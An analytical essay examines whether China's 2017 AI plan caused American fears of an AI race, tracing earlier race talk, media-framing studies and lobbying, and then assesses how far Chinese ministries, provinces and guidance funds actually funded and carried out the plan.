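The journalist Yi-Ling Liu wrote in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026) that American fears of losing an AI race to China "emerged in 2017", and her next sentence is about the State Council's plan. This comes close to the strong form of the causal claim, that Washington had no such fear until the plan set it off. The researcher Lis Siegel also began her history of the race story with the 2017 plan, in an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

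The weak form of the claim is that the rivalry already existed and the plan gave people a date and a document to cite. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* has wording that fits this version. It describes public statements and national plans from both governments as having "reinforced" a zero-sum dynamic, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The word "reinforced" implies that the dynamic already existed.

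If the strong form is right, Americans should have talked little about competing with China in AI before July 2017 and much more soon afterwards. If the weak form is right, the talk should have started earlier and grown for several reasons, and people should often cite the plan.

### Race talk before July 2017

The Pentagon was the first to connect AI with Chinese power. It had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and on precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. By November 2014, officials thought Russia and China were catching up with this second offset, and Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third. Robert Work made AI and autonomous machines the centre of this Third Offset.

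More than two years before the plan, AI was already part of American competition with China. Officials feared Chinese missiles and sensors and saw AI as a way to counter them, but they did not yet describe China as a competitor in AI itself.

That idea appeared in October 2016, when the Obama White House published two reports on AI. One was a research plan with a chart of journal articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network", the technique behind most recent progress. Their number grew about sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and China overtook the United States as the country publishing the most, even among articles cited at least once. The Washington Post reported the comparison under the headline "China has now eclipsed us in AI research".

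The headline was exaggerated. The chart covered journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and a single citation is weak evidence of quality. Still, nine months before the State Council released its AI plan, a major American newspaper reported that China had overtaken the United States in AI.

The other White House report, on the future of AI, recommended that the government monitor the state of AI in other countries, especially for milestones. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of AI guidelines and listed this report among those with at least a paragraph on military use, dual use or an AI arms race. His table combines all three subjects in one category, so it doesn't show how much the White House wrote about arms races.

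Some Americans later saw the Chinese plan as a copy of these reports. In September 2017, two months after the plan's release, the magazine Foreign Policy published an article headlined *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017). It described three White House reports from late 2016, including a December one on jobs, all of which concluded that machine learning would transform the economy and national security. On this reading, China was acting on what the Obama administration had already concluded.

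The next document was a study from the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh examined Chinese investment in American start-ups working on AI, robotics and other new technologies. They warned that China was gaining access to technology with military uses through deals that the US government's investment screening committee had no power to stop. The Pentagon didn't publish the study until January 2018, but officials were circulating drafts in early 2017, and The New York Times described the findings that April. In June, Reuters reported that the government was considering new limits on Chinese investment in AI.

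The press had begun writing about a Chinese challenge in the same months. In February 2017 The New York Times reported that the United States no longer had a strategic monopoly on AI, which it described as the key to the next generation of warfare. In May it ran the headline "Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?"

The chronology contradicts the strong form of the claim, at least as a statement about when the fear first appeared. Its defenders can reasonably reply that reporters for the May article had spoken to two professors who had consulted on a coming multibillion-dollar Chinese programme, so American alarm that spring was partly a response to the plan before it was published. But this can't explain the October 2016 chart or the Pentagon study, which was about purchases that Chinese investors had already made.

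### Putin, trade and Xinjiang

Even a sharp rise in race talk after July 2017 would be hard to attribute to the plan, because much else happened in the following months. On 1 September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Three days later Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and he named China first and Russia second.

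Putin's remark implied a single winner, who would rule the world, whereas the Chinese plan's goal for 2030 leaves room for other leaders. But Russia was a minor power in AI, so an American who took Putin seriously had to look elsewhere for a likely winner. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens by quoting Putin, calls the view behind his remark commonplace in world capitals, and then gives China's 2030 goal as one example of a national AI plan. It goes on to criticise the "AI arms race" narrative as a mistaken view of the risks. Because the two statements came only six weeks apart, it is very hard to tell which had more effect on someone who heard both.

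The wider turn in American policy towards competition between states was probably more important than either. The White House made that turn in its National Security Strategy of December 2017, and a month later the Pentagon's defence strategy ranked such competition above terrorism. Officials who accepted that view would have looked for a Chinese threat in any important technology.

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a political science study, used Google's Gemini model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each country described the other. It found that American uncertainty about China's intentions had declined steadily, and that American language became adversarial in March 2018 and stayed that way. Chinese language did the same in May 2019.

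March 2018 came eight months after the plan. That same month, the US trade representative published the case against Chinese industrial policy and Trump announced tariffs, which makes trade the more obvious trigger. In May 2019, trade talks broke down and Washington put the telecoms company Huawei on its export blacklist. The study covers relations in general, so it can't show when Americans became alarmed about AI in particular. But it suggests that the talk about AI was hardening while American talk about China was hardening more broadly.

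The researchers also found that earlier confrontational statements from the United States predicted Chinese hostility, while nationalist language in Beijing and statements about China's own capabilities or interests did not. If the result holds, American talk of a race may have helped make China the adversary it described. This kind of statistical model can show that one side's statements tended to come first, but it is less able to rule out a third cause, such as a new tariff, that provoked both governments in turn.

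Surveillance in Xinjiang changed what Americans thought was at stake in AI. From 2017 the authorities in this western region detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and police used face recognition and data analysis to watch the rest. As journalists and human rights groups documented the system in 2018 and 2019, it became the standard example of how an authoritarian state uses AI. Commentators could now argue that Chinese leadership in AI would spread repression abroad, an argument that had very little to do with the plan's output targets for 2030.

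### Counting the race frame

*Mainframes*, a 2020 study by Georgetown's CSET, is the most direct attempt to measure race language. It searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for what it called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

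The number of articles using the race frame kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the plan. CSET also sorted uses of the frame by purpose. Most writers used it to explain how the world is. A growing share either criticised the frame or used it for "motivation", to persuade readers that something had to change. The Americans most often associated with the motivational use came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

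A year later, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise for CSET with 7.9 million articles published by 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It then searched for terms such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage" within about 20 characters of a mention of AI, and compared the competition frame with three others.

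| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

The share again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out. There was no new peak in 2017 or 2018, when one would expect it if the plan had created the frame. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that foreign policy writers adopted the language of competition from 2012 to 2015, and that the general press may have picked it up from them.

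The result rules out the idea that Americans first described AI as a race because of the plan. It is much less useful for dating when they began to describe a race *with China*, because the researchers counted races between any actors, including companies. Google was the organisation mentioned most often alongside the frame. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned and foreign governments 1.4%, although a search for organisations may well miss a plain reference to "China".

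The mix of outlets is another reason for doubt. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, had the most uses of the competition frame. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30%. Many of those releases were presumably about business rivals, and some may have announced programming contests, because "competition" was one of the search terms.

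The peak in 2015 probably came from an open letter unrelated to China. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it that July, warning against "a military AI arms race" and calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter received wide coverage, and its wording is just what the search was designed to find. The killer robots frame reached its highest share in the same year, which Imbrie and colleagues connected with the campaign against such weapons. There were also far fewer articles about AI in 2015, so one well-publicised letter could change the percentages substantially.

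Measuring race language as a share of AI articles can also hide its growth. The figures for 2020 imply about 56,000 articles on AI that year, close to half the total for all nine years, and most were routine business news. If articles about a race with China tripled while all articles about AI quintupled, the share would fall. A better test would count the articles that mention AI, China and a race together, month by month from 2015 to 2019, and check whether the trend changes in July 2017, September 2017 or March 2018. Neither CSET study counts articles about China separately.

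In the second study, only about one AI article in 74 used the competition frame, so most newspaper readers seldom saw it. If the race framing shaped American policy, it did so through a fairly small number of speeches, reports and specialist articles, which are hard to trace by counting articles in the general press.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed a 300,000-word sample of statements about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Four frames dominated. One of them, which he calls "Journey-Race", was characteristic of the industry. Company speakers used it very consistently, while campaigners and academics switched between many frames. Because the sample dates from long after 2017, it is better evidence of how the race framing survives than of how it began.

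### What the critics object to

The earliest academic criticism came within seven months of the plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a conference paper of February 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race and argued that both were dangerous. Even if nobody was racing yet, the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make governments less willing to cooperate. An actual race would make both problems worse and could lead to conflict. They proposed describing AI as a shared project instead.

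Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the consequences of race rhetoric and did not measure its frequency, but their account is useful evidence of its origins because they wrote soon after the plan's release. They described the rhetoric as increasingly common and thought it reflected real changes in strategy. Their examples were companies competing for a small pool of researchers and countries such as China announcing goals for world leadership. In their account, then, the plan contributed to a trend that also had a commercial source.

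Other scholars have looked for deeper causes. He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war" and concluded that the main force behind the idea was securitisation, the process by which officials come to treat a subject as a matter of national security. This is easy to do with AI because it has both civilian and military uses. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney's article on the racial side of the rhetoric, traced the language to a belief in a "clash of civilizations" and to much older American stereotypes of Asian people. Both explanations would apply even if Beijing had never published a plan, but they don't explain why the alarm about AI grew when it did, since the stereotypes are more than a century old and AI had military uses long before 2014.

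By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was making a stronger argument, about a different race, the one to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he examined the belief that the first country to build it would gain permanent dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his account of what this belief assumes, which is that AI can speed up AI research itself and that, beyond a certain point, the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh allowed that AI might eventually reach such a point, but he called it a fiction that China and the United States were already racing towards it.

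He and Kristy Loke set out the political half of the argument in The Wire China. They wrote that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification. They accepted that competition and rivalry between the two countries in AI were inevitable for now, but disputed that AGI was the goal.

Talk of this race became common only several years after the plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke date American claims about it from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, one of the plan's translators, puts the change slightly earlier. He says that in 2021 and 2022, people who had worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general began to worry that China in particular, as an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first. That concern led to the export controls of October 2022.

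People who say that the 2017 plan started "the AI race" often treat two fears as one continuous story. One is that the United States would lose its lead in an important industry and its military applications, and the other is that the loser of a race to AGI would never get another chance. Somebody could have held the first fear for years without arriving at the second, and the plan is an unlikely source for the second because it barely mentions AGI.

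### The argument from company interests

Liu's article is mainly about the people who spread the race framing. She drew much of it from a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that paper as *When the chips are down*, an unpublished manuscript dated 28 April 2026. The manuscript's subtitle calls technology companies and investors "power brokers" in the US-China race.

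The argument is that companies found the threat of China useful for getting what they already wanted. Liu gives many examples, and these are some of the clearest:

| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Freedom to develop features such as face recognition | American firms would fall behind Chinese ones |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | China would gain a military advantage |
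| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests | The bill would let China take the lead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules | More than 30 mentions of China in one submission to the government |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
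| Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips | America would win by selling its technology to the world |

Some of them benefited. Liu reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Samm Sacks of New America told her it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal would get it done.

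The last two rows of the table complicate a simple version of the argument. Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the same race, so the framing didn't serve a single industry programme. Everyone had come to use it to make their case, including people who disagreed with each other. This fits Sacks' remark rather well. Lobbyists use an argument because officials already respond to it, so officials' concern about China must have come first, at least in part.

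Nearly all the examples also date from 2018 or later, after the National Security Strategy. That is too late to explain how the framing began, but they are good evidence of how it spread and why it lasted. For the first reaction to the plan, Liu cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank, that compared the moment with the space race. She also repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project and said that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. This is an early case of a company using the threat for its own ends, but a pitch to intelligence officials explains little of the public talk.

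A motive also does not show that a belief is insincere or wrong. Liu acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". She also discloses that her publication's primary funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, two institutions that she thinks helped turn the Biden administration towards a race for AGI. CSET's record is mixed, however, because its researchers wrote in *Mainframes* that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals".

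Domestic pressure to compete can come from the military and politicians as well as from companies. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need can. Military services want budgets and politicians want to look strong, and both were true in Washington long before AI companies had much to lobby for.

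### The case that the race is real

If China was catching up, Americans might have noticed without the plan or lobbyists. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether it was in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* They sorted papers from two large scientific databases by whether the authors worked in China, the United States, both or elsewhere, then compared the two countries' output, quality and topics. Chinese researchers had previously taken up the same AI topics as Americans after a delay, but by 2018 the delay had disappeared. Chinese researchers were publishing more papers than Americans, although they were still behind on measures of quality.

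The date matters here. Research takes years to fund, carry out and publish, so a plan issued in July 2017 can hardly have closed a gap by 2018. Chinese AI was rising for older reasons, which Min and colleagues identify as open access to algorithms and papers, scientists returning from abroad and weakly protected data. American experts would have seen the result at their own conferences. (The study repeats two familiar mistakes about the plan, describing it as a policy that "commits to" global leadership by 2025. Its measurements don't depend on that sentence.)

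*Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of race language. Williams wrote it in a personal capacity while at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He calls the struggle for leadership in AI "the defining geopolitical contest of the twenty-first century", and bases this on Xi Jinping's recent statements and actions. In June 2024 Xi told scientists to feel a new urgency on the "main battlefield of international competition", and that July the party's leadership put emerging technologies, with AI foremost, at the centre of its economic programme. The Chinese military wants AI to help it leapfrog American forces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones.

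Williams makes it difficult to regard the rivalry as an American invention. Xi's reference to a battlefield sounds competitive without any mistranslation. But Xi was addressing a conference on science and technology in general, and Williams moves quickly from there to AI. He also acknowledges contrary evidence, a RAND study of Chinese military writings from 2017 to 2022 that found considerable insecurity about China's position in military AI.

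NIPP (2026), an American institute that studies defence policy, defends the race view on different grounds. It argues that technology races are really about politics, and that this one is a race because the American and Chinese governments want incompatible things from the world order and AI is a means of getting them. On this view, the race did not begin with any document about technology, Chinese or American. The plan would be a symptom of the political conflict, and Washington would have been right to worry about Chinese AI even if the State Council's goals had been modest.

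Both defences are weak where they move from rivalry to race. Williams expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, in a contest lasting decades, and he thinks the country that uses AI most successfully will gain the advantage. Countries did compete over electricity, but that competition had no winner. He does treat AGI as a possible turning point, but concedes that its arrival is speculative. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, makes the same objection to the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, which treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

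So the two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the United States and China are rivals, and Williams accepts that AI is a general technology that will take decades to spread. They disagree about what the United States should do. Williams wants rapid adoption, export controls and no "undue regulation that exaggerates AI's risks". In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke object that talk of a race gives companies an argument against regulation at home and makes international cooperation on AI harder. They want Washington to work with Beijing on the risks.

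### Without the plan

Much of American policy would probably have gone ahead on schedule if the State Council had never issued the plan or had kept it internal. The Pentagon study of Chinese investment was already circulating, and in August 2018 Congress strengthened the investment-screening committee in the same defence act that created the NSCAI. The trade case could still have rested on Made in China 2025. The 2022 chip controls grew out of concerns about military computing and AGI that were only remotely connected to the 2017 plan.

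Without the 2017 plan, Americans looking for a Chinese document to cite would still have found one. The innovation strategy of May 2016 had the same 2030 date, and the AI plan issued that month promised that Chinese firms would lead the world in key areas. The 2017 plan was more quotable because it was the only one of the three to combine AI, world leadership and a deadline with the authority of the cabinet.

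In the case of 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, a strong Chinese competitor was enough to start American talk of a race, without a document like the AI plan. In 2018 and 2019 American politicians and telecoms companies talked constantly about a "race to 5G", and Trump declared in April 2019 that America must win it. China had no equivalent plan for 5G, which was one item among many in broader programmes, but it had Huawei, the world's largest maker of network equipment.

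The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, adopted an AI strategy in October 2017 and later aimed to be among the world's leading countries in AI by 2031. On paper this goal is quite similar to China's, but nobody in Washington feared losing a race to the Emirates. By early 2019, according to CNAS, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, but only China's became a regular subject of American speeches. Readers reacted to China's plan because they already thought China could carry it out.

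Without the plan's timetable, Schmidt would have had no three steps to recite in November 2017, and the NSCAI could not have written that China had declared its intent to lead by 2030. Warnings about Chinese AI would have rested on publication charts and investment estimates, which are easier to dispute and harder to remember than a date. The plan most likely made a difference of its own by adding urgency, because people who believe a rival has set a deadline have less patience for long research programmes or slow negotiations.

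Urgency is still central to the argument, but its source has changed. In 2026 *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, criticised a paper in which Anthropic wrote that there was "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition. Anthropic believed time was limited because it expected very fast progress in AI. Williams also based his whole 2025 case on material newer than the 2017 plan, which he doesn't cite.

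## Budgets and local action: how far the plan bound anyone

Americans reacted to the plan because they thought Chinese officials would carry it out. The plan put a ministry in charge but included no budget and no penalty for failure. What officials did next is better evidence of how far it bound them than its wording. Much of the action took place in provinces and cities, with money the State Council had never promised.

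### From the State Council to a police bureau

An American law normally specifies who will do what, under what authority and with how much money. In a 2025 essay on the AI Plus programme, Matt Sheehan writes that a Chinese technology plan is closer to a vague executive order, but one that also reaches local officials, investors, university presidents and even parents choosing a degree for their child (*China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*). He calls this process "call-and-response".

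In its 2017 plan, the State Council set out a few goals and a very long list of technologies it wanted someone to develop. In his 2018 article for MacroPolo, Sheehan looked at the plan as a Chinese mayor would. The goals were too abstract to be much use, but a mayor could search the list, which runs from parcel sorting to maritime robots, for anything that suited the city. Central officials used this "wish list" to name what they wanted and left the rest of the country to decide what to deliver.

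Ministries then turn parts of the list into shorter plans. In December 2017, the industry ministry issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). It sets measurable performance goals of a kind that the State Council's plan lacks. By 2020, face-recognition systems would identify people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex moving scenes. Speech recognition in Chinese would be 96% accurate on average, and translation between Chinese and English more than 85% accurate. Diagnostic software would miss fewer than 1% of cases of common diseases in medical images. Chips for training neural networks would perform 128 trillion calculations a second.

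Someone could check these figures, unlike the goal of becoming the world's main centre of innovation. But checking them requires an agreed test, and the ministry listed standard test data among the things China still had to build. According to Ding, the ministry had also brought in 30 leading companies to help develop the indicators. Companies that help set their own targets will probably choose ones they expect to reach, so the goals may have been precise but not very demanding.

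Local officials can respond by subsidising companies, buying AI products, hosting trials of new technology or setting up investment funds. By the end of 2018 more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies, as Ding wrote in a later essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Two of Sheehan's examples show how much the responses varied. The police in Changping, a district of Beijing, ordered 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) of software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing announced an AI venture fund of 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) and research subsidies of 5 million yuan for each company that moved there.

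Sheehan thought officials did this mainly to win promotion. The Communist Party assesses officials before promoting them, and the State Council's endorsement made AI a new way to stand out. The party doesn't publish its criteria, so this is an informed guess about motives, though it explains why a police bureau and a development zone would both respond to the same document.

Sheehan contrasted the AI plan with high-speed rail. Beijing knew who was responsible for building the railways, but it had no such control over AI because private companies were doing most of the development. He thought the looser method suited a technology with uses in hundreds of industries, which no central planner could foresee. He expected it to work better for spreading proven technology than for producing scientific breakthroughs, and expected officials to waste tens of billions of dollars.

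Some parts of the effort were more like the railways. One project had a ministry's backing, a deadline and a clear measure of success. The science ministry announced it in October 2017, and it aimed to develop AI chips by 2021 that would beat Nvidia's M40 processor by a factor of 20 in performance and energy efficiency.

Creemers had this kind of clarity in mind when he wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot". In the analysis he wrote with colleagues, he compared the plan with an earlier Chinese drive to spread information technology through the economy and government. Officials had wanted that drive to improve public services and give Beijing more information about what local governments were doing, but these aims sometimes conflicted. Internet use grew rapidly, but officials paid too little attention to security and compatibility, and the resulting problems persisted in 2017.

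### Sixteen agencies and no single owner

In November 2017 the science ministry opened the implementation office that the plan had called for, with 15 other agencies taking part. New America reported that three military organisations had seats in it. The office only partly meets the first test of a commitment, which is whether a body is responsible for carrying it out. Its job was to coordinate the work, and with so many members it would be hard to blame any one of them if China missed its goals.

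The agencies were also rivals. The Internet Plus plan of 2016 had put four of them in charge of developing the AI industry. A year later the State Council put the new office under the science ministry and didn't mention the other three. The planning commission got a leading place in the office anyway, and the industry ministry published its own action plan the following month. Ding saw a precedent in the drafting of a national science plan in the early 2000s, which involved about 2,000 officials, researchers and managers. Their infighting became so bitter that prominent Chinese scientists criticised the draft in *Nature*.

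Ding used this history to answer the second of the four myths in his 2018 study, that China's approach to AI was monolithic and directed from the top. He argued that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests under a broad signal from the central government. Two of the other myths concerned when Chinese planning began and who was winning an arms race. The fourth was that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. He countered it by citing a book by researchers at Tencent and a government institute that called for "strong regulations". But he also noted that of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong.

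He answered the arms-race myth with the index on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. Each score is the average of four parts and is an estimate of the country's share of the world's AI capability.

| Part of Ding's index | What he measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of chip production, and funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
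| Research | AI experts, and presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, investment in them, and funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

Some of the index's measures are crude. The number of phone users is a poor measure of the quality of a country's data or whether anyone can use it. The research figures include conference presentations from 2015, which are old for this field. China's share of the world's funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, so the choice of year matters. The equal weighting is also arbitrary, since some Chinese executives thought that data mattered most. But on Ding's figures, data would have to count about five times as much as each of the other parts for China to draw level.

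The index measures where China stood in 2018, so it can't show how hard anyone was trying to change that. It does suggest that the 2020 goal of keeping pace with the most advanced countries was ambitious. Yet when Allen visited China in 2018, he found that its leaders believed they had already reached the top tier, two years early. The goal did not constrain officials much, because they could consider it met even though one careful estimate put China's capability at half of America's.

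The provinces varied, as the ministries did. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, found that local governments carried much of the responsibility for developing AI but went about it differently because their interests and abilities differed. Some had started before the plan. Allen cited a Tsinghua University analysis of policy documents, which found that the most important basis for regional AI policies was Made in China 2025, the manufacturing plan of 2015. The analysis came out only a year after the AI plan, so it may understate the plan's later influence. Still, the finding is a reason not to credit the AI plan with everything local officials did after it.

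### Announced money and spent money

The second test is whether anyone assigned resources. Chinese governments announced very large sums for AI, but an announcement is weak evidence of spending. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the American government, tried to compare the two countries' research budgets. They found it unclear how much of the planned Chinese money was being spent, who was providing it or who was receiving it.

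Allen wrote that two regional governments had each "committed" to investing 100 billion yuan, but his sources are news stories about funds that Shanghai and Tianjin planned to set up. Tianjin's 2018 announcement doesn't show that it had raised the money for the smaller, $5 billion fund it had announced the year before. New America could find no major resources behind the big AI industrial park that Beijing announced in January 2018.

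Most of the large figures come from government guidance funds, a type of state-backed venture capital fund. A central or local government puts in a small part of the capital and invites state companies, banks and private investors to supply the rest. The fund then buys stakes in companies, usually over several years. The announced size is therefore a fundraising target, and much of the money would have to come from investors who haven't yet agreed to contribute.

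Acharya and Arnold estimated that guidance funds invested far less in AI than their announced targets suggested. They started with 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology and had combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had reportedly raised no more than a third of their targets by late 2018, which reduced the total to $209 billion. If managers invested a fifth of that each year, an unusually fast pace, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. Most of the funds also backed other technologies, so Acharya and Arnold estimated that between $2 billion and $8 billion went to AI businesses. Even the higher figure is little more than 1% of the announced total, and they suspected that the real figure was lower.

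The gap between targets and capital later narrowed. By 2022 the funds had raised $940 billion, about half their combined target of $1.86 trillion, according to CSET. Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that, excluding funds for infrastructure partnerships, investors had promised 6.44 trillion yuan by the end of 2024 against a target of 10.39 trillion, though they may not have paid all of it in.

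China's national chip fund did receive large sums. Allen reported in 2019 that the fund had invested 138.7 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in its first phase and would reportedly invest 300 billion yuan in a second. According to Wang, the second phase began later that year with 204 billion yuan, about a third less than the reported sum.

### What the spending estimates count

Allen's figure of "tens of billions of dollars" includes Made in China 2025 as well as the AI plan, and he didn't say what period it covers or how he reached it. Acharya and Arnold explained each step of CSET's much lower estimate, which covers only research and development.

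They began with the finance ministry's figures for research spending in all fields, then estimated what share went to AI. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation and put the share at 1% to 3%. For applied research, they read the descriptions of 594 projects that the government had opened to bids. Only 22 clearly involved AI, while 85 did under a looser definition that included robots and "smart" systems. After allowing for the size of the programmes, they put the share at 3% to 10%. The military figure was mostly guesswork, because they had to assume that some unexplained science spending was for defence and that the armed forces devoted a similar share of it to AI.

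The total came to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, about the same order of magnitude as what the American government planned to spend in 2020. Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in the exact range, but they were fairly sure that the Chinese government wasn't spending tens of billions a year on AI research.

Newer figures are much larger, and they count different things again.

| Source | Sum | What it counts |
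|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold | $2.0–8.4 billion in 2018 | Public research and development on AI |
| Acharya and Arnold | $2–8 billion in 2018 | Guidance funds' investments in AI businesses |
| Allen | "Tens of billions", no period | All government spending on AI under two national plans |
| SCCEI | About $210 billion over a decade | Government venture funds' investments in AI-related companies |
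| Tech Wire Asia | $56 billion in 2025, a forecast | Government share of capital spending on AI |
| China Banking News | 1.24 trillion yuan in 2025 | Government budget for science and technology in all fields |
| Trivium China | 2 trillion yuan over five years, a projection | Total investment in data infrastructure |

The $210 billion comes from *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy. It reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries, 23% of it in AI-related companies. That is about $20 billion a year, well above CSET's estimate for 2018. The definition of an AI company probably explains part of the difference. The brief refers to both 1.4 million AI-related companies and just over 9,000 AI companies, and a company with AI in its business registration may spend most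 of its money on something else.

The $56 billion forecast is from Bank of America, as reported by Tech Wire Asia (2025). The bank expected total capital spending on AI in China of $84 billion to $98 billion that year, including $24 billion from internet companies. Capital spending pays for things like data centres and chips, so dividing the $56 billion by CSET's figure doesn't show how fast government support for research has grown. The science budget in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* is larger still because it covers every field from agriculture to space.

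The last row of the table is a recent case where a reader could easily mistake an official estimate of future economic activity for a government budget, as with the plan's output targets in 2017. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for data centres. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had given that number 18 months earlier, as a projection of the total investment that new guidelines would bring about.

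Chinese public spending on AI may still be large. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* judged in 2025 that government-led funding for AI in China probably exceeded federal and state funding in the United States, although American private investment was far larger. The South China Morning Post reported on a later CSET study of more than 18,000 Chinese military contracts, which found that China's armed forces might be spending at least as much on AI as America's. But much of the recent money comes from recent decisions. The government set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and a 100 billion yuan venture fund for AI and other priority industries less than a year later. These funds are better evidence of Beijing's priorities in 2025 than of its commitments in 2017.

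### Promotion and its limits

The third test is whether failure has consequences. An official who ignored the plan might miss a promotion, but that incentive is tied to visible activity during the official's time in the job. Wang writes that local officials change posts every three to five years and favour investments that show progress before their next review. The party could reward officials for responding to the plan, but hardly anyone who launched an AI project in 2017 could expect to be in the same post in 2030, so it would be hard to hold them to the plan's final goal.

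Some responses also required almost nothing of officials. When Xi gave new instructions on AI in 2025, provincial leaders held special meetings and publicly declared their support, a ritual that Lingua Sinica identifies as *biaotai*. Such declarations show that officials have noticed what the leadership wants, but a budget line or a signed purchase is much better evidence that they are acting on it.

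The firmest obligations in the system fall on entrepreneurs, and nobody in Beijing is bound in a similar way to the 2030 goal. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on the stock exchange. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Investors have pursued founders' own assets, and founders who can't pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

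Rewarding activity also produces waste. Since a boom in 2023, many data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. The planning commission has told local governments not to duplicate each other's investments and has tightened approval for new centres. It would hardly have needed to do this if local governments had been following a detailed national blueprint.

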